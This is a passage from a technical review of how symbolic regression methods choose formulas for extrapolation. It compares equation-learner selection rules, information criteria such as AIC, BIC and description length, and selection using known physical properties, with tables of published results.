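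### A right formula that training did not find

On F-3, nine of the ten runs ended in an approximation that replaced (1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) with a multiple of (x₁ + x₁x₂)cos(βx₁). It fitted the labelled data to within the noise but was wrong outside the range of that data. The search had failed to find the true formula. If any candidate had contained it, the rule should have chosen it, because it uses fewer units.

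When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, training found the right formula every time. A practitioner wouldn't know which units to remove, but could train with several sets of units and pool the results. On F-3, the rule should then have picked the right formula, since it was sparser than the other and fitted equally well.

### Data with no simple true formula in the pool

Martius and Lampert also tested their method on measurements from atomic physics. Atoms struck by electrons emit X-rays at energies that depend on the element. The energy is roughly proportional to the square of the atomic number Z (Moseley's law), but the exact relationship involves interactions among many electrons and has no closed formula. They used elements with Z from 10 to 91 for training and validation and predicted the energies for Z from 92 to 100.

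Here the rule returned the Z² law without the smaller corrections. Martius and Lampert therefore dropped the unit count and selected by validation error alone, using ten validation points per split. The equation learner then did about as well as support vector regression, a standard curve-fitting method, and clearly better than the standard network. For a target regime this close to the training data, a formula with several small correction terms was more useful than a short one.

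The cart and pendulum violated the method's main assumption, that the network can represent the true formula. Two of the system's equations have sin²(x₂) + 1 in the denominator, and the 2016 network could not divide. Just outside the training range, the standard network's error was 0.018 and the equation learner's was 0.062. Further out, both were poor. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes more generally that criteria meant to identify the true model are most natural when the candidate class contains that model. When it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the simplest good fit to extrapolate best.

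### From ranks to normalised scores

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division to the last layer of the network and replaced the rank-based selection rule. They report that the old rule failed to select the right network in complicated cases. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so networks with practically the same validation error can get very different ranks.

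Their new rule minimises

0.5ṽ² + 0.5s̃²,

where ṽ is the validation error and s̃ the number of active units, each rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest value in the pool to 1 for the highest. Five invented candidates show the effect. Suppose the noise is 0.01 and model D is the true formula.

| Model | Validation error | Active units | Sum of squared ranks | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
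| A | 0.0100 | 9 | 10 | 0.222 |
| B | 0.0101 | 11 | 20 | 0.395 |
| C | 0.0102 | 12 | 34 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.0103 | 6 | 20 | 0.056 |
| E | 0.0400 | 3 | 26 | 0.500 |

The first four models fit equally well for practical purposes, but the rank rule picks A because D ranks fourth on validation error. The normalised rule treats the four errors as nearly equal, so it picks D.

Normalising has its own weakness, because the scale depends on the worst model in the pool. If the pool also includes a failed training run with a validation error of 1.0 and seven active units, model E's error of 0.04 rescales to only 0.03, its score drops to about 0.0005, and the rule picks E, even though E's error is four times the noise. The rank rule still picks A. Anyone using the normalised rule should remove failed runs first.

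Sahoo and colleagues got much better results on the old formulas. On F-3, the median extrapolation error was 0.01, against 0.35 for the 2016 method. But they had also changed the network, the training and the range of penalties, and they didn't apply the old selection rule to the new networks. Their results therefore can't show that the new rule caused the improvement, especially since the original failure on F-3 came from the search.

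The new training also used some information about the target regime. Every 50 passes through the data, Sahoo and colleagues drew unlabelled inputs from the whole range in which they expected to test the network. The expected outputs lay between −3 and 3, and they penalised the network for outputs beyond ±10 on these inputs, as well as for small or negative denominators. A practitioner can do this only if they know roughly where the target inputs will lie and how large the outputs can become.

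### Adding 40 labelled points from the target regime

Sahoo and colleagues proposed a second rule for cases where a few target labels are available. It minimises

0.5ṽ² + 0.5ṽ_ex²,

where ṽ_ex is the normalised error on 40 labelled points from the target regime. This is target-label selection, meaning that labelled target data help to choose the model. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023), in *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, object that the target regime is then no longer truly unseen.

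The 40 points are useful for comparing rules, however, because they show roughly how good the best model in the pool was. Sahoo and colleagues generated eight random formulas and ran the method ten times on each. The table gives the median extrapolation errors and, for scale, the error from predicting zero everywhere.

| Formula | Validation error and sparsity | Validation error and 40 target points | Predicting zero |
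|---|---|---|---|
| RE2-1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 6.73 |
| RE2-2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 2.57 |
| RE2-3 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| RE2-4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.36 |
| RE3-1 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.65 |
| RE3-2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 72.26 |
| RE3-3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 17.67 |
| RE3-4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.15 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that without target points the system cannot identify the right formula in most cases, but their table supports a weaker claim. On three of the eight formulas (RE2-4, RE3-3 and RE3-4), the median error is the same with and without target labels. On RE2-3 and RE3-1, which they mark as not learned to a satisfactory precision, both selection rules did badly, so the missing labels were not the main problem. The labels clearly lowered the median error on the other three. On one of these, RE2-1, the pools typically contained a model with an error of about 0.02, but the label-free rule chose one with an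 error of about 0.27. The selection regret of roughly 0.25 is many times the achievable error but only about 4 percent of the formula's scale.

Medians don't show the bad runs, though, and a practitioner may have only one run. On RE3-2, the worst of the ten errors was 4.65 without target labels and 0.06 with them. On RE3-4, where the medians agree, the worst error was 1.64 without labels and 0.52 with them. In these two cases, the labels helped most by protecting against an occasional very bad choice.

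Having labels did not lead to accurate predictions when the pool contained no good model. For support vector regression on RE2-3, the 40 labelled points cut the error from 17.72 to 0.59, which is still worse than predicting zero.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights in both rules using the same test problems. They varied the balance between validation error and sparsity and counted how many of the formulas in their experiments each setting identified correctly. That count requires knowing the true formulas, so even the label-free rule was designed using target information. This probably did little harm to that rule, because the results did not differ significantly for weights on validation error between 0.3 and 0.9. Still, the reported errors don't measure how the rule would perform with weights fixed before the test.

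The search over weights also showed that sparsity became counterproductive once the 40 target points were available, so the second formula has no sparsity term. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that counting units is a misleading measure of simplicity. For example, a product of a sine and a cosine equals half the sum of two sines. Training may find the longer version more easily, and a unit count penalises it even though it is the same function and extrapolates just as well. Labelled target points don't penalise it, because both versions have the same error on them.

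For the cart and pendulum, the network with division and 40 target points had a median error of 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the original equation learner. However, one of the ten runs had an error of 4.20.

Sahoo and colleagues then used the method to control a simulated cart, with the task of swinging its hanging pendulum upright. They collected training data by pushing the cart at random, which mostly left the pendulum near the bottom. They made one further recording with stronger random pushes for model selection. With one recording for training and one for validation, the learned formula let the controller complete the swing-up in most cases. Validating on the stronger pushes is an example of withheld-regime validation, in which the practitioner gathers labels a little beyond the training regime without having to reach the target regime.

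### Letting experts set the price of each operation

A complexity measure can be finer than a count of units if it penalizes some operations more than others. In *Informed Equation Learning*, Werner, Junginger and colleagues (2021) measure complexity as Σ c_u n_u, where n_u is the number of active weights attached to operations of type u and c_u is a factor chosen by an expert. For engine data, their experts set c_u to 1 for addition, 2 for multiplication and squaring, 3 for a square root, 5 for division, logarithms and exponentials, and 10 for a cosine. Experts can also forbid combinations, such as a cosine of a cosine. The training penalty and the selection rule both use the same factors.

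Werner and colleagues tested how the complexity penalties on cosines and squares affect which formula is selected. Their data were 10,000 points from y = 8cos(0.5x) − 4 between −1 and 1, where the curve looks like a parabola, with noise of 0.01. They trained 78 candidates at each of 19 ratios between the two penalties and selected by validation error and complexity. The selected formula was periodic when cosines had the lower penalty and polynomial when squares did. When the penalties were equal, the selected formula was usually a polynomial, which they attribute to training converging more easily on squares.

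Extrapolation depends heavily on this choice. At x = 4 the true value is −7.3, while the parabola that best fits the training range gives −11.7.

The 10,000 data points are enough to tell the two curves apart, although Werner and colleagues describe the data as strongly ambiguous. The root-mean-square gap between the cosine and the best parabola is 0.0016, about a sixth of the noise. By the likelihood calculation used earlier for the cosine and its power series, about 400 points would give odds of 150 to 1 in favour of the cosine. However, the correct formula lowers the validation error by only about 1 percent, which barely affects a score that rescales errors across the whole pool. The choice then depends on the complexity penalties. A statistical criterion that accounts for the number of points could have used the evidence that the normalised rule discarded.

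Penalties that experts assign to functions help if the experts are right, but the engine experts' high penalty on cosines would have led to the wrong formula here. Kubalík and colleagues add that such expert knowledge may be hard to define reliably, because unusual nested expressions are sometimes useful.

In other tests by Werner and colleagues, the label-free rule performed about as well as selection with 40 target points on seven formulas built from sines, cosines, products and divisions. On four harder formulas, most of them with logarithms or exponentials, selection with the target points worked better.

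Werner and colleagues' most informative real data set was the power loss of an electric machine. The training data covered about 80 percent of the operating range of the currents and the motor speed, and the test data covered all of it. They selected formulas by validation error and complexity and got a median error of 0.03 watts, or 0.02 with the experts' complexity weights. All five runs gave the same quadratic formula in two currents. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve-fitting method, had an error of 0.92 watts.

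The same selection rule did very badly with formulas from PySR, a program that searches by repeatedly mutating and recombining formulas. In two configurations, the median errors were 188 and 230 watts. When Werner and colleagues used PySR's own selection rule instead, the medians fell to 0.47 and 0.02 watts. The formulas it selected had 19 and 17 parameters, compared with 9 and 8 for those the first rule had chosen. PySR had therefore found accurate formulas, and nearly all of the error was selection regret. The first rule's dependence on the worst candidates would explain this. If some formulas in the pool miss by 1,000 watts, as a constant prediction does here, rescaling makes an error of 230 watts look small compared with a reduction of nine parameters.

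Their second real data set, the torque of a combustion engine, cannot test extrapolation because they split the readings at random. Within the range of the data, including complexity in the selection score reduced the median formula from 448 parameters to 65 but raised the error from 1.44 to 2.48 newton-metres.

### What later work has changed

Later researchers have built a family of methods on the equation learner by changing the search, the available operations and the selection rule.

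Kubalík and Babuška (2025) write in *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* that gradient-based training tends to settle early on a poor structure, which is what happened on F-3. Their method keeps a population of networks, recombines and mutates their structures, and uses gradient steps only to tune the weights.

The 2018 version of division is also limited because it allows only positive denominators, on the argument that measured quantities never become infinite. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) explain in *Complex Equation Learner* why this restriction is difficult to remove. Suppose the true function is 1/x and the model is 1/(x + a), so the right value of a is zero. The direction in which each data point pulls a depends on the sign of a/(x(x + a)³), which changes at x = 0 and x = −a. Points on either side of a boundary pull in opposite directions and largely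 cancel out.

They let the weights be complex numbers during training, so that a can move around the obstacle instead of through it. They tested this on four fractions whose denominators reach zero inside the training range. On new points from that range, the 2018 network had mean squared errors between 130 and 1,300, while the complex version's errors stayed below 3 × 10⁻⁶. Sines and cosines remain hard to learn over wide ranges, because their oscillations cause the same cancellation. Garmaev and colleagues note that success in learning them often depends on starting the training near the answer.

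Researchers now rely less on unit counts and hand-set weights to select a formula. Kubalík and colleagues choose among the least complex models by validation error and agreement with known properties of the system, and Soltani and colleagues compare statistical criteria such as description length.

One can also keep several formulas instead of committing to one. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, have a large language model propose formulas, fit the coefficients, and keep up to 24 of the best. For each input, they make the width of the prediction interval proportional to the spread of the kept formulas' predictions around the combined prediction. They choose the constant of proportionality so that the intervals contain 90 percent of the true values in held-out data from the training regime. Neither the search nor the calibration uses labels from the target regime.

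They tested this on 109 problems with separate test sets beyond the training range, and counted an interval method as successful on a problem if its intervals covered at least 88 percent of the target values. In their best configuration, constant-width intervals succeeded on 58 problems and intervals scaled by disagreement succeeded on 100, with the same central predictions. Inside the training range, both kinds covered about 90 percent of the target values. Scaling also raised the number of successes from 28 to 68 for formulas from another search method that uses no language model.

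In the typical problem, a standard score for fit and complexity put almost all the weight on one formula, so Cham and colleagues had to flatten the weights to make about eight formulas count. A score can thus give one formula nearly all the weight even though a constant-width interval around that formula's predictions fails outside the range of the labelled data. Disagreement among formulas can reveal this only when their predictions differ in the target regime, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

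### What experiments with a known formula can show

When researchers generate data from a formula, they can compute correct answers at any distance from the training range and check whether the right formula was among the candidates. They can rarely do either with measured data. These experiments are therefore well suited to separating search failures from selection failures and to finding the conditions under which a selection rule fails.

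These experiments are poorly suited to testing whether simplicity is a good guide to real systems. Sahoo and colleagues generated their eight random formulas with their own network architecture, using sparse random connections, so each true formula was sparse and the network could represent it. A preference for sparse formulas is sensible under those conditions, but success there is little evidence that the preference would work for systems whose laws need many small terms or operations that the network lacks. Each formula also holds everywhere by construction, so the experiments do not test cases where the system behaves differently in the target regime, as a metal does once it starts to bend permanently.

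Most of these tests also used favourable data, with thousands of points and noise of about 1 percent of the output's scale. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, show that above some noise level no method can recover the true formula from a finite data set. A low-noise result doesn't show how close a practitioner's own data are to that limit. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) lists data sampling and the learner's built-in biases among the other factors that affect benchmark results.

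It is hard to judge whether a method has recovered the formula, because two correct expressions may look different and software can't always establish that they are equal. Garmaev and colleagues therefore use a low extrapolation error as a practical sign of recovery. This sign is reliable only within the range tested. For example, the five-unit formula for F-2 would have passed a test that ended at x₂ = 2.

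Real measurements beyond the training range are scarce in these experiments. On the X-ray data, the simplest formula that fitted was too simple. On the electric machine, choosing the simplest formula that fitted gave an almost exact answer with one pool of formulas and an error of about 200 watts with another.

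## Comparisons of information criteria for choosing formulas

The selection rules for equation learners combined error with the number of active units, and their designers had to choose how to weight the two. Information criteria take this weighting from statistical theory, and researchers can use them to select one formula from a Pareto front.

### Why a Pareto front does not name a winner

Simpler formulas on a Pareto front are always less accurate, so choosing a formula requires a criterion from outside the front for how much extra accuracy justifies added complexity.

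Taking the lowest training error means always taking the most complex formula on the front. PySR can instead compute a score, which *SymTorch* (2026) writes as

score_j = −ln(L_j/L_{j−1}) / (C_j − C_{j−1}),

where L_j is the loss of formula j (here its mean squared error), C_j is its complexity, and j − 1 is the next simpler formula on the front. The highest score goes to the formula with the largest proportional drop in loss per added unit of complexity. PySR's "best" rule, its default according to PySR's *Features and Options*, applies the score only to sufficiently accurate formulas. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) gives the limit as 1.5 times the lowest loss. The number of data points does not enter the score, so a 5 percent drop in loss counts the same with ten points as with ten thousand.

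Information criteria do take the amount of data into account. Let ℓ be the log-likelihood of a formula with its best-fitting parameters, p the number of those parameters and n the number of data points. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the description length (DL) are

AIC = −2ℓ + 2p,

BIC = −2ℓ + p ln n,

DL = −ℓ + k ln u + Σ ln c_j − (p/2) ln 3 + Σ (½ ln I_ii + ln|θ_i|).

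Lower values are better for all three criteria. In the description length (DL), k is the number of nodes (operators, variables and constants) in the formula and u is the number of different symbols among them. The c_j are whole-number constants and the θ_i are fitted parameters. I_ii is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls when parameter i moves away from its best value. Choosing the formula with the lowest DL is called the minimum description length principle.

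The rules give different results in this invented example. The data are 100 points spread evenly over [−1, 1], the noise has a known standard deviation of 0.4, and the search has returned three formulas. The table omits the constant that all three formulas share and counts every fitted parameter as the same symbol.

| Formula | Nodes | Parameters | Mean squared error | PySR score | AIC | BIC | DL | Prediction at x = 4 |
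|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.022x | 3 | 1 | 0.1627 | – | 103.7 | 106.3 | 56.3 | 4.1 |
| 1.137 sin(x) | 4 | 1 | 0.1583 | 0.0275 | 100.9 | 103.5 | 57.1 | −0.9 |
| x(1.4 − 0.63·x·x) | 9 | 2 | 0.1536 | 0.0060 | 100.0 | 105.2 | 64.2 | −34.7 |

The cubic has the lowest error and the best AIC, the sine has the best PySR score and BIC, and the straight line has the shortest description length. Inside the training range, no two of these formulas differ by more than about 0.25, which is well below the noise.

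AIC and BIC penalize the line and the sine equally because each has one parameter. Description length also penalizes structure, by 3 ln 3 = 3.3 for the line and 4 ln 4 = 5.5 for the sine. This difference of 2.2 outweighs the sine's better fit, which lowers its description length by only 1.4 relative to the line's. With twice as many points and the same mean squared errors, description length would select the sine and BIC would select the cubic.

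### How the code length is built

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, derives the description-length criterion by imagining a sender who must transmit the data in the shortest possible message. The sender transmits a formula and then the corrections that turn its predictions into the data. A good formula shortens the corrections by more than its own length. Desmond measures length in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

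Under an efficient code, the corrections take −ℓ nats. There are u^k ways to fill k nodes with u symbols, so the structure takes k ln u nats. A fitted parameter must be rounded to some step Δ before it is sent. A coarser step takes fewer nats but worsens the fit, and the best compromise is Δ = √(12/I_ii). Sending the parameter then takes ln(|θ_i|/Δ) nats plus ln 2 for its sign, which gives the last two terms of the formula. A parameter that the data determine precisely therefore takes more nats to send.

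Desmond objects to the usual practice of choosing a formula from the Pareto front of complexity and error. He argues that the two have no common unit, so any rule for choosing a point on the front is a heuristic with "no rigorous justification". He compares the PySR score to inventing a trade-off between fit and number of parameters without knowing Bayesian theory. Changing the definition of complexity can also change which formulas are on the front. Description length expresses fit and complexity in the same unit.

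This still leaves an arbitrary choice, as Desmond explains. The description length is approximately the negative logarithm of a formula's Bayesian probability, under a prior that makes structurally complex formulas less likely, and someone has to choose that prior. The advantage over a heuristic score is that the assumption is explicit and its influence shrinks as data accumulate.

Desmond combines this criterion with an exhaustive search that generates every formula of up to about ten nodes from a chosen set of operators. The search can miss a formula within those limits only if it fails to fit the formula's parameters. Otherwise, if the true formula is within the limits, a wrong choice is a selection failure.

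### Ranking the true formula

Soltani and colleagues tested the criteria on seven known functions with one to ten inputs. For each function, they drew 100 training points and added noise at a single level, 10 percent of the output's standard deviation. The candidates were the true formula and the 100 altered versions of it described earlier. They computed AIC, BIC and description length with the true noise level, which a practitioner usually has to estimate.

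They also tested a corrected AIC, which adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) for small samples, and an estimate of in-sample error. The estimate refits each formula to 200 simulated data sets and penalises it if its predictions follow the simulated noise. The table gives the rank of the true formula over the seven functions. A rank of 1 would mean the criterion selected it.

| Criterion | Mean rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
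|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 61.7 | 21 | 91 |
| In-sample error | 31.7 | 7 | 74 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 | 15 |
| Corrected AIC | 7.4 | 4 | 12 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 | 11 |
| Description length | 5.1 | 2 | 8 |

No criterion ranked the true formula first for any of the seven functions, but keeping the eight best formulas by description length would have retained it every time.

Description length's lead over BIC is weak evidence, because BIC ranked the true formula higher on four of the seven functions and had a median rank of 5, against 6 for description length. The ranks for training error are also odd. Every altered version was supposed to fit better than the true formula, so the true formula should have ranked last, at 101. Refitting its coefficients before the ranking would explain the discrepancy, but Soltani and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

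On six of the seven functions, the top few formulas chosen by description length included one with the lowest or nearly the lowest test error. On the seventh, a ratio of polynomials, the criterion's penalty seems to have been too strong. But all 10,000 test inputs for each function came from the same intervals as the training inputs, so the study did not measure extrapolation error.

### Selecting from real searches

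Formulas made by altering the true one may not resemble the candidates that a search produces. In *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, Kronberger, Olivetti de França and colleagues (2026) ran a genetic search 100 times on each of 34 problems and applied the criteria to the same Pareto fronts. They estimated that choosing a formula by description length would give a lower test error than choosing by AIC 89 percent of the time, and a lower test error than choosing by BIC 73 percent of the time.

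With the structural term (k ln u plus the code length of the constants) added to BIC, description length had almost no advantage, at 52 percent. The gain therefore came from penalizing operators as well as parameters. A genetic search can add a sine or an extra variable without adding a parameter, and plain BIC accepts any such addition that improves the fit.

The penalty matters most when data are scarce. On one problem with ten inputs and 50 training points, the formulas chosen by BIC had a median R² of −1.63, worse than predicting the mean, while those chosen by description length had a median of 0.80. With 1,000 points, both were above 0.995. Description length worked badly as the only goal of the search, because the population settled too early on formulas that were too short. Kronberger and colleagues recommend searching for accuracy and brevity as separate goals and applying the criterion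 afterwards.

The results are less favourable on real data. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, ran PySR on 20 real data sets and computed the rank correlation of test error with training error, AIC, BIC, description length and the PySR score. None of these criteria was reliable on all the data sets. Criteria that mostly reward accuracy often led to overfitting, while those that mostly reward simplicity could lead to underfitting. The PySR score helped on some data sets but was unstable from one to another.

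Soltani and colleagues suggest that the likelihood may have been wrong for some of those data sets. The criteria usually assume independent Gaussian errors, but that assumption failed in one of Kronberger and colleagues' problems, which used readings taken over time from a chemical distillation tower. The readings were shuffled before being split into training and test sets, and AIC gave the best test error, probably because neighbouring readings ended up in both sets.

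Scientists who use the PySR score sometimes choose a formula other than the one with the highest score. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) does not choose by the top score alone, because doing so is likely to favour formulas that leave out secondary effects. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) chooses a few formulas mainly for accuracy and excludes any that become infinite inside the sampled domain, though this check would miss a formula that becomes infinite just outside that domain.

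### Evidence from beyond the training range

Kronberger and colleagues come closest to a direct test, using measurements of friction in rough pipes. They plotted the top 25 formulas chosen by each criterion over a wider range than the data covered. Many of those chosen by AIC and BIC behaved erratically there, while those chosen by description length came closer to the behaviour physics predicts. They judged this from the plots and did not report prediction errors for the wider range.

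In another of their problems, the training inputs ran from 0.05 to 10 and the test inputs from −0.5 to 10.5. About a tenth of the test points lay slightly outside the training range, so the test scores still mostly measure interpolation. The median R² was 0.979 with AIC, 0.990 with BIC and 0.996 with description length.

Astronomers have applied the exhaustive search to questions where extrapolation matters more. Desmond reports a search for formulas for the universe's expansion rate, H, as a function of redshift z. Redshift measures how much the universe has stretched light on its way to us, and so how far back we are looking. The standard formula is H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³), where H₀ is today's rate and Ω_Λ and Ω_m are the shares of dark energy and matter. The formula with the shortest description length was H² = θ(1 + z)² for 32 measurements from ageing galaxies, and H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z)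 for 1,590 supernovae. Their description lengths were 7.1 and 4.9 nats shorter than the standard formula's, which correspond to odds of about 1,240 and 136 to 1 in their favour.

Desmond does not conclude that the standard formula is wrong. The selected formulas are shorter and give very similar curves over the limited range of the data, but the curves differ greatly far outside it. At redshift z = 9, with matter making up 30 percent of today's total energy density, the standard formula gives an expansion rate about 17 times today's, while the two selected formulas give 10 times and 100,000 times.

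When the target regime has no labelled data, researchers can still test a criterion against a known answer by using simulated data. Desmond describes a search for a formula relating the gravity that a galaxy's visible matter should produce to the acceleration that astronomers observe. In nearly all the well-ranked formulas, the observed acceleration approached a constant as the gravity from visible matter went to zero. Converting description lengths into probabilities gave this behaviour a probability of about 1. It did the same for mock data generated from a formula in which the acceleration falls to zero as the square root of that gravity, so the criterion was nearly certain of the wrong behaviour outside the range of the data.

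Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, varied the noise in a similar experiment. They simulated gravitational lensing by 150 galaxy clusters whose dark matter followed a standard density profile, θ₀/(r(θ₁ + r)²), where r is the distance from the centre. With errors of 1 or 5 percent, description length selected the true profile. With errors of 20, 40 or 60 percent, it selected θ₀/(r²(r + 1)) instead.

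Both profiles fall as 1/r³ far from the centre, where the data were most precise. Near the centre, the true density varies as 1/r and the selected one as 1/r², so reducing r by a factor of 100 there multiplies the true density by 100 and the selected one by 10,000. The selected formula would therefore extrapolate well outwards but badly inwards. The true profile stayed in the top ten at every noise level, so keeping several formulas would have revealed the disagreement. Current surveys have errors of roughly 40 to 60 percent.

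### Lowest error against the PySR score

Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, used both the formula with the lowest training error and the one with the highest PySR score. They mainly asked whether extra training points labelled by another model help. They defined extrapolation points as the tenth of the points in the sparsest parts of the input space. Such points may still have labelled neighbours on several sides, so this is a milder test than leaving the training range.

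When Ramlan and Kronberger labelled the extra points with the lowest-error formula and ran a new search on the enlarged data, the new score-selected formula had lower error than the original one in the sparse regions of all six data sets. The error fell by only 0.7 percent on red wine, but by 14 percent or more on two others. This suggests the lowest-error formula had captured something the original score-selected one had missed. But they report only percentage changes from each method's own starting error, so the results don't show which selection rule extrapolates better.

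They recommend using validation error in the dense region to decide whether to keep the synthetic data, since good performance there almost always went with good performance in the sparse region. The red wine data contain a clear exception, where labels from a neural network lowered the score-selected formula's error by 7 percent in the dense region but raised it by 31 percent in the sparse one.

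### The premise that extrapolation requires

None of these criteria uses inputs from the target regime. AIC corrects the training fit to estimate how well a formula will predict new data from the same source. In-sample error is narrower because it covers only new labels at the training inputs. BIC and description length measure how well a formula accounts for the labels already observed.

Description lengths can be read as Bayesian probabilities for the formulas, and each formula's probability also applies to its predictions in the target regime. In the invented example, the probabilities are about 71 percent for the line, 29 percent for the sine and 0.03 percent for the cubic. The forecast at x = 4 is then 4.1 with probability 0.71 and −0.9 with probability 0.29.

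Anyone relying on that forecast must assume that the prior describes the system, so that a law with k nodes really is less likely by a factor of u^k before any data arrive. They must also assume that the true law is among the candidates and continues to hold in the target regime. Compression of the observed data does not directly support any of these assumptions. Kronberger and colleagues say their experiments do not test whether the structural prior matches the way real functions arise. They also found that a larger or smaller structural penalty would have worked better on individual data sets.

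The choice of operators is part of the same assumption. Without sines, the search in the invented example would have left only the line and the cubic on the front. The PySR score and BIC would then both have picked the cubic, changing the prediction at x = 4 from −0.9 to −34.7. Setting the complexity of a sine to 10, the value the engine experts gave a cosine, has the same effect. The sine formula then has a complexity of 13 and drops off the front, because the cubic has both a lower complexity, 9, and a lower error. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* leaves these weights to the user, arguing that the simplest expression is the one the user finds easiest to interpret. That definition is reasonable for someone reading formulas, but an expression that is easy to interpret need not extrapolate well.

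Desmond gives a case where the prior decided the result. Theories of the early universe's rapid expansion need a formula for the energy of a field φ, and effectively only three measured numbers constrain it. With the k ln u prior, the winner was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is short but unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. He then kept the same measurements but used a prior learned from published formulas. This prior favours familiar combinations of operators, and the winner became θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another.

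## Experiments that use known properties of the system in place of target labels

Engineers often know something about the target regime that information criteria do not use. They may know that a magnet's pull fades with distance, or that a robot stays where it is when its motors are off, even under conditions nobody has measured. Without any labels, they can run each candidate model on inputs from the target regime and check whether its outputs have the known property.

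### How a property becomes an error

Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020), in *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge*, write each property as an equation or an inequality and test it on synthetic inputs, points they generate without measuring the output. If the output should never fall as x rises, they draw pairs with x₁ < x₂ and compute

max(f(x₁) − f(x₂), 0)²,

which is zero when the outputs of model f are in the right order and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. If swapping two inputs should make no difference, the error is (f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₂, x₁))². For a robot with its motors off, it is the squared difference between the predicted next position and the current one. The average of these terms is the model's constraint error.

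Checking a known property can rule out models that violate it but cannot rank the rest. Suppose a practitioner is choosing between the cosine and its power-series polynomial, and knows that the output always lies between −1 and 1. The polynomial breaks these limits at x = 4, with a squared violation of about 7.1. But it stays within them up to about x = 3.46, so synthetic inputs that stop at 3 would not reveal that it is already badly wrong there. Knowing that the curve is symmetric about zero would not help either, because both formulas are symmetric.

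Constraint error cannot be the only criterion for choosing a model, because Kubalík, Derner and Babuška found trivial formulas that had no constraint error but fitted the measurements badly. They also point out that a model may satisfy a property at every sampled point and still violate it elsewhere.

### The acceptance rule

In 2023 the same three researchers built constraint errors into a network based on the equation learner, which they call N4SR. Over the course of training, Kubalík and colleagues minimise the error on the training data, the constraint errors, a penalty for invalid operations such as division by values near zero, and a sparsity penalty. A run takes 90,000 steps, and each step produces a slightly different network, so a single run supplies a whole candidate pool. The selection rule compares each new network with the best one so far:

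1. If the new network is less complex, it becomes the best so far.
2. If it is more complex, the rule rejects it.
3. If the two are equally complex, the new network replaces the old one only if its validation error, each of its constraint errors and each of its errors from invalid operations are no higher.

The rule needs no target labels and no chosen trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. But it always puts simplicity first, so it could select a simpler network with a much worse fit. During training, a further condition rejects networks whose validation error is more than 1.5 times the average for the networks chosen in recent rounds. Because that average depends on which networks were chosen, the limit can loosen from one round to the next.

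When two networks are equally complex, the rule replaces the one that training produced first only if the other is at least as good on every measure. The later network is therefore rejected if a single constraint error is slightly higher, even if its validation error is half as large.

### Four test problems

Kubalík and colleagues ran the method 50 times on each of four problems. In one, the model predicts a wheeled robot's next position from its current position, heading and commanded speeds. The known properties are that the robot's x coordinate should not change when the motors are off, when it turns on the spot, or when it drives parallel to the y-axis. The test simulates three recorded drives, feeding each prediction back into the model. The commands in the training and test drives came from the same ranges, so the simulation mainly tests whether errors build up over time.

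The magnetic problem is a clearer case of extrapolation. An electromagnet under a rail pulls on an iron ball, and the model predicts the force from the horizontal distance between them. The measurements reach 2.7 centimetres to either side of the magnet, and the target regime extends to 7.5 centimetres. The force should always pull the ball towards the magnet and be equally strong on both sides. It should be zero directly above the magnet, strongest at 0.8 centimetres, and weaker beyond that. The test labels in the target regime come from an empirical formula for the force.

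Two resistors r₁ and r₂ in parallel have a combined resistance of r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The training values go up to 20 ohms, and the target values range from 20 to 40 ohms. Training and validation use either 500 or only 10 labelled points. Swapping the resistors should not change the combined resistance, two equal resistors should have half the resistance of one, and the combined resistance should never exceed that of either resistor.

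The last problem is to model the force between a tyre and a wet road as a function of wheel slip. Of the 110 labelled points, 10 lie near the peak in the force, where the noise is greater, and the other 100 lie farther out on both sides. Kubalík and colleagues treat the peak as the extrapolation region, although it is a sparsely sampled region inside the range of the data.

### Comparison with labelled target points

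Kubalík and colleagues compared their rule with one that selects models using only their complexity and their error on labelled target points, similar to the 40-point rule for the equation learner. They used 40 such points on three of the problems and do not describe such a set for the robot. Another variant selects with target labels but ignores the known properties during training. The table gives median errors in the target regime, except for the robot, where the figure is the median of the summed error on the three test drives. The resistor results are for a network with a general set of operations.

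| Problem | Trained with properties, selected by N4SR's rule | Trained with properties, selected with target labels | Trained without properties, selected with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1.43 | 1.23 | 5.52 |
| Magnetic force | 0.00527 | 0.00142 | 0.246 |
| Resistors, 500 points | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.702 |
| Resistors, 10 points | 1.235 | 1.157 | 2.370 |
| Tyre force | 0.00551 | 0.00340 | 0.0130 |

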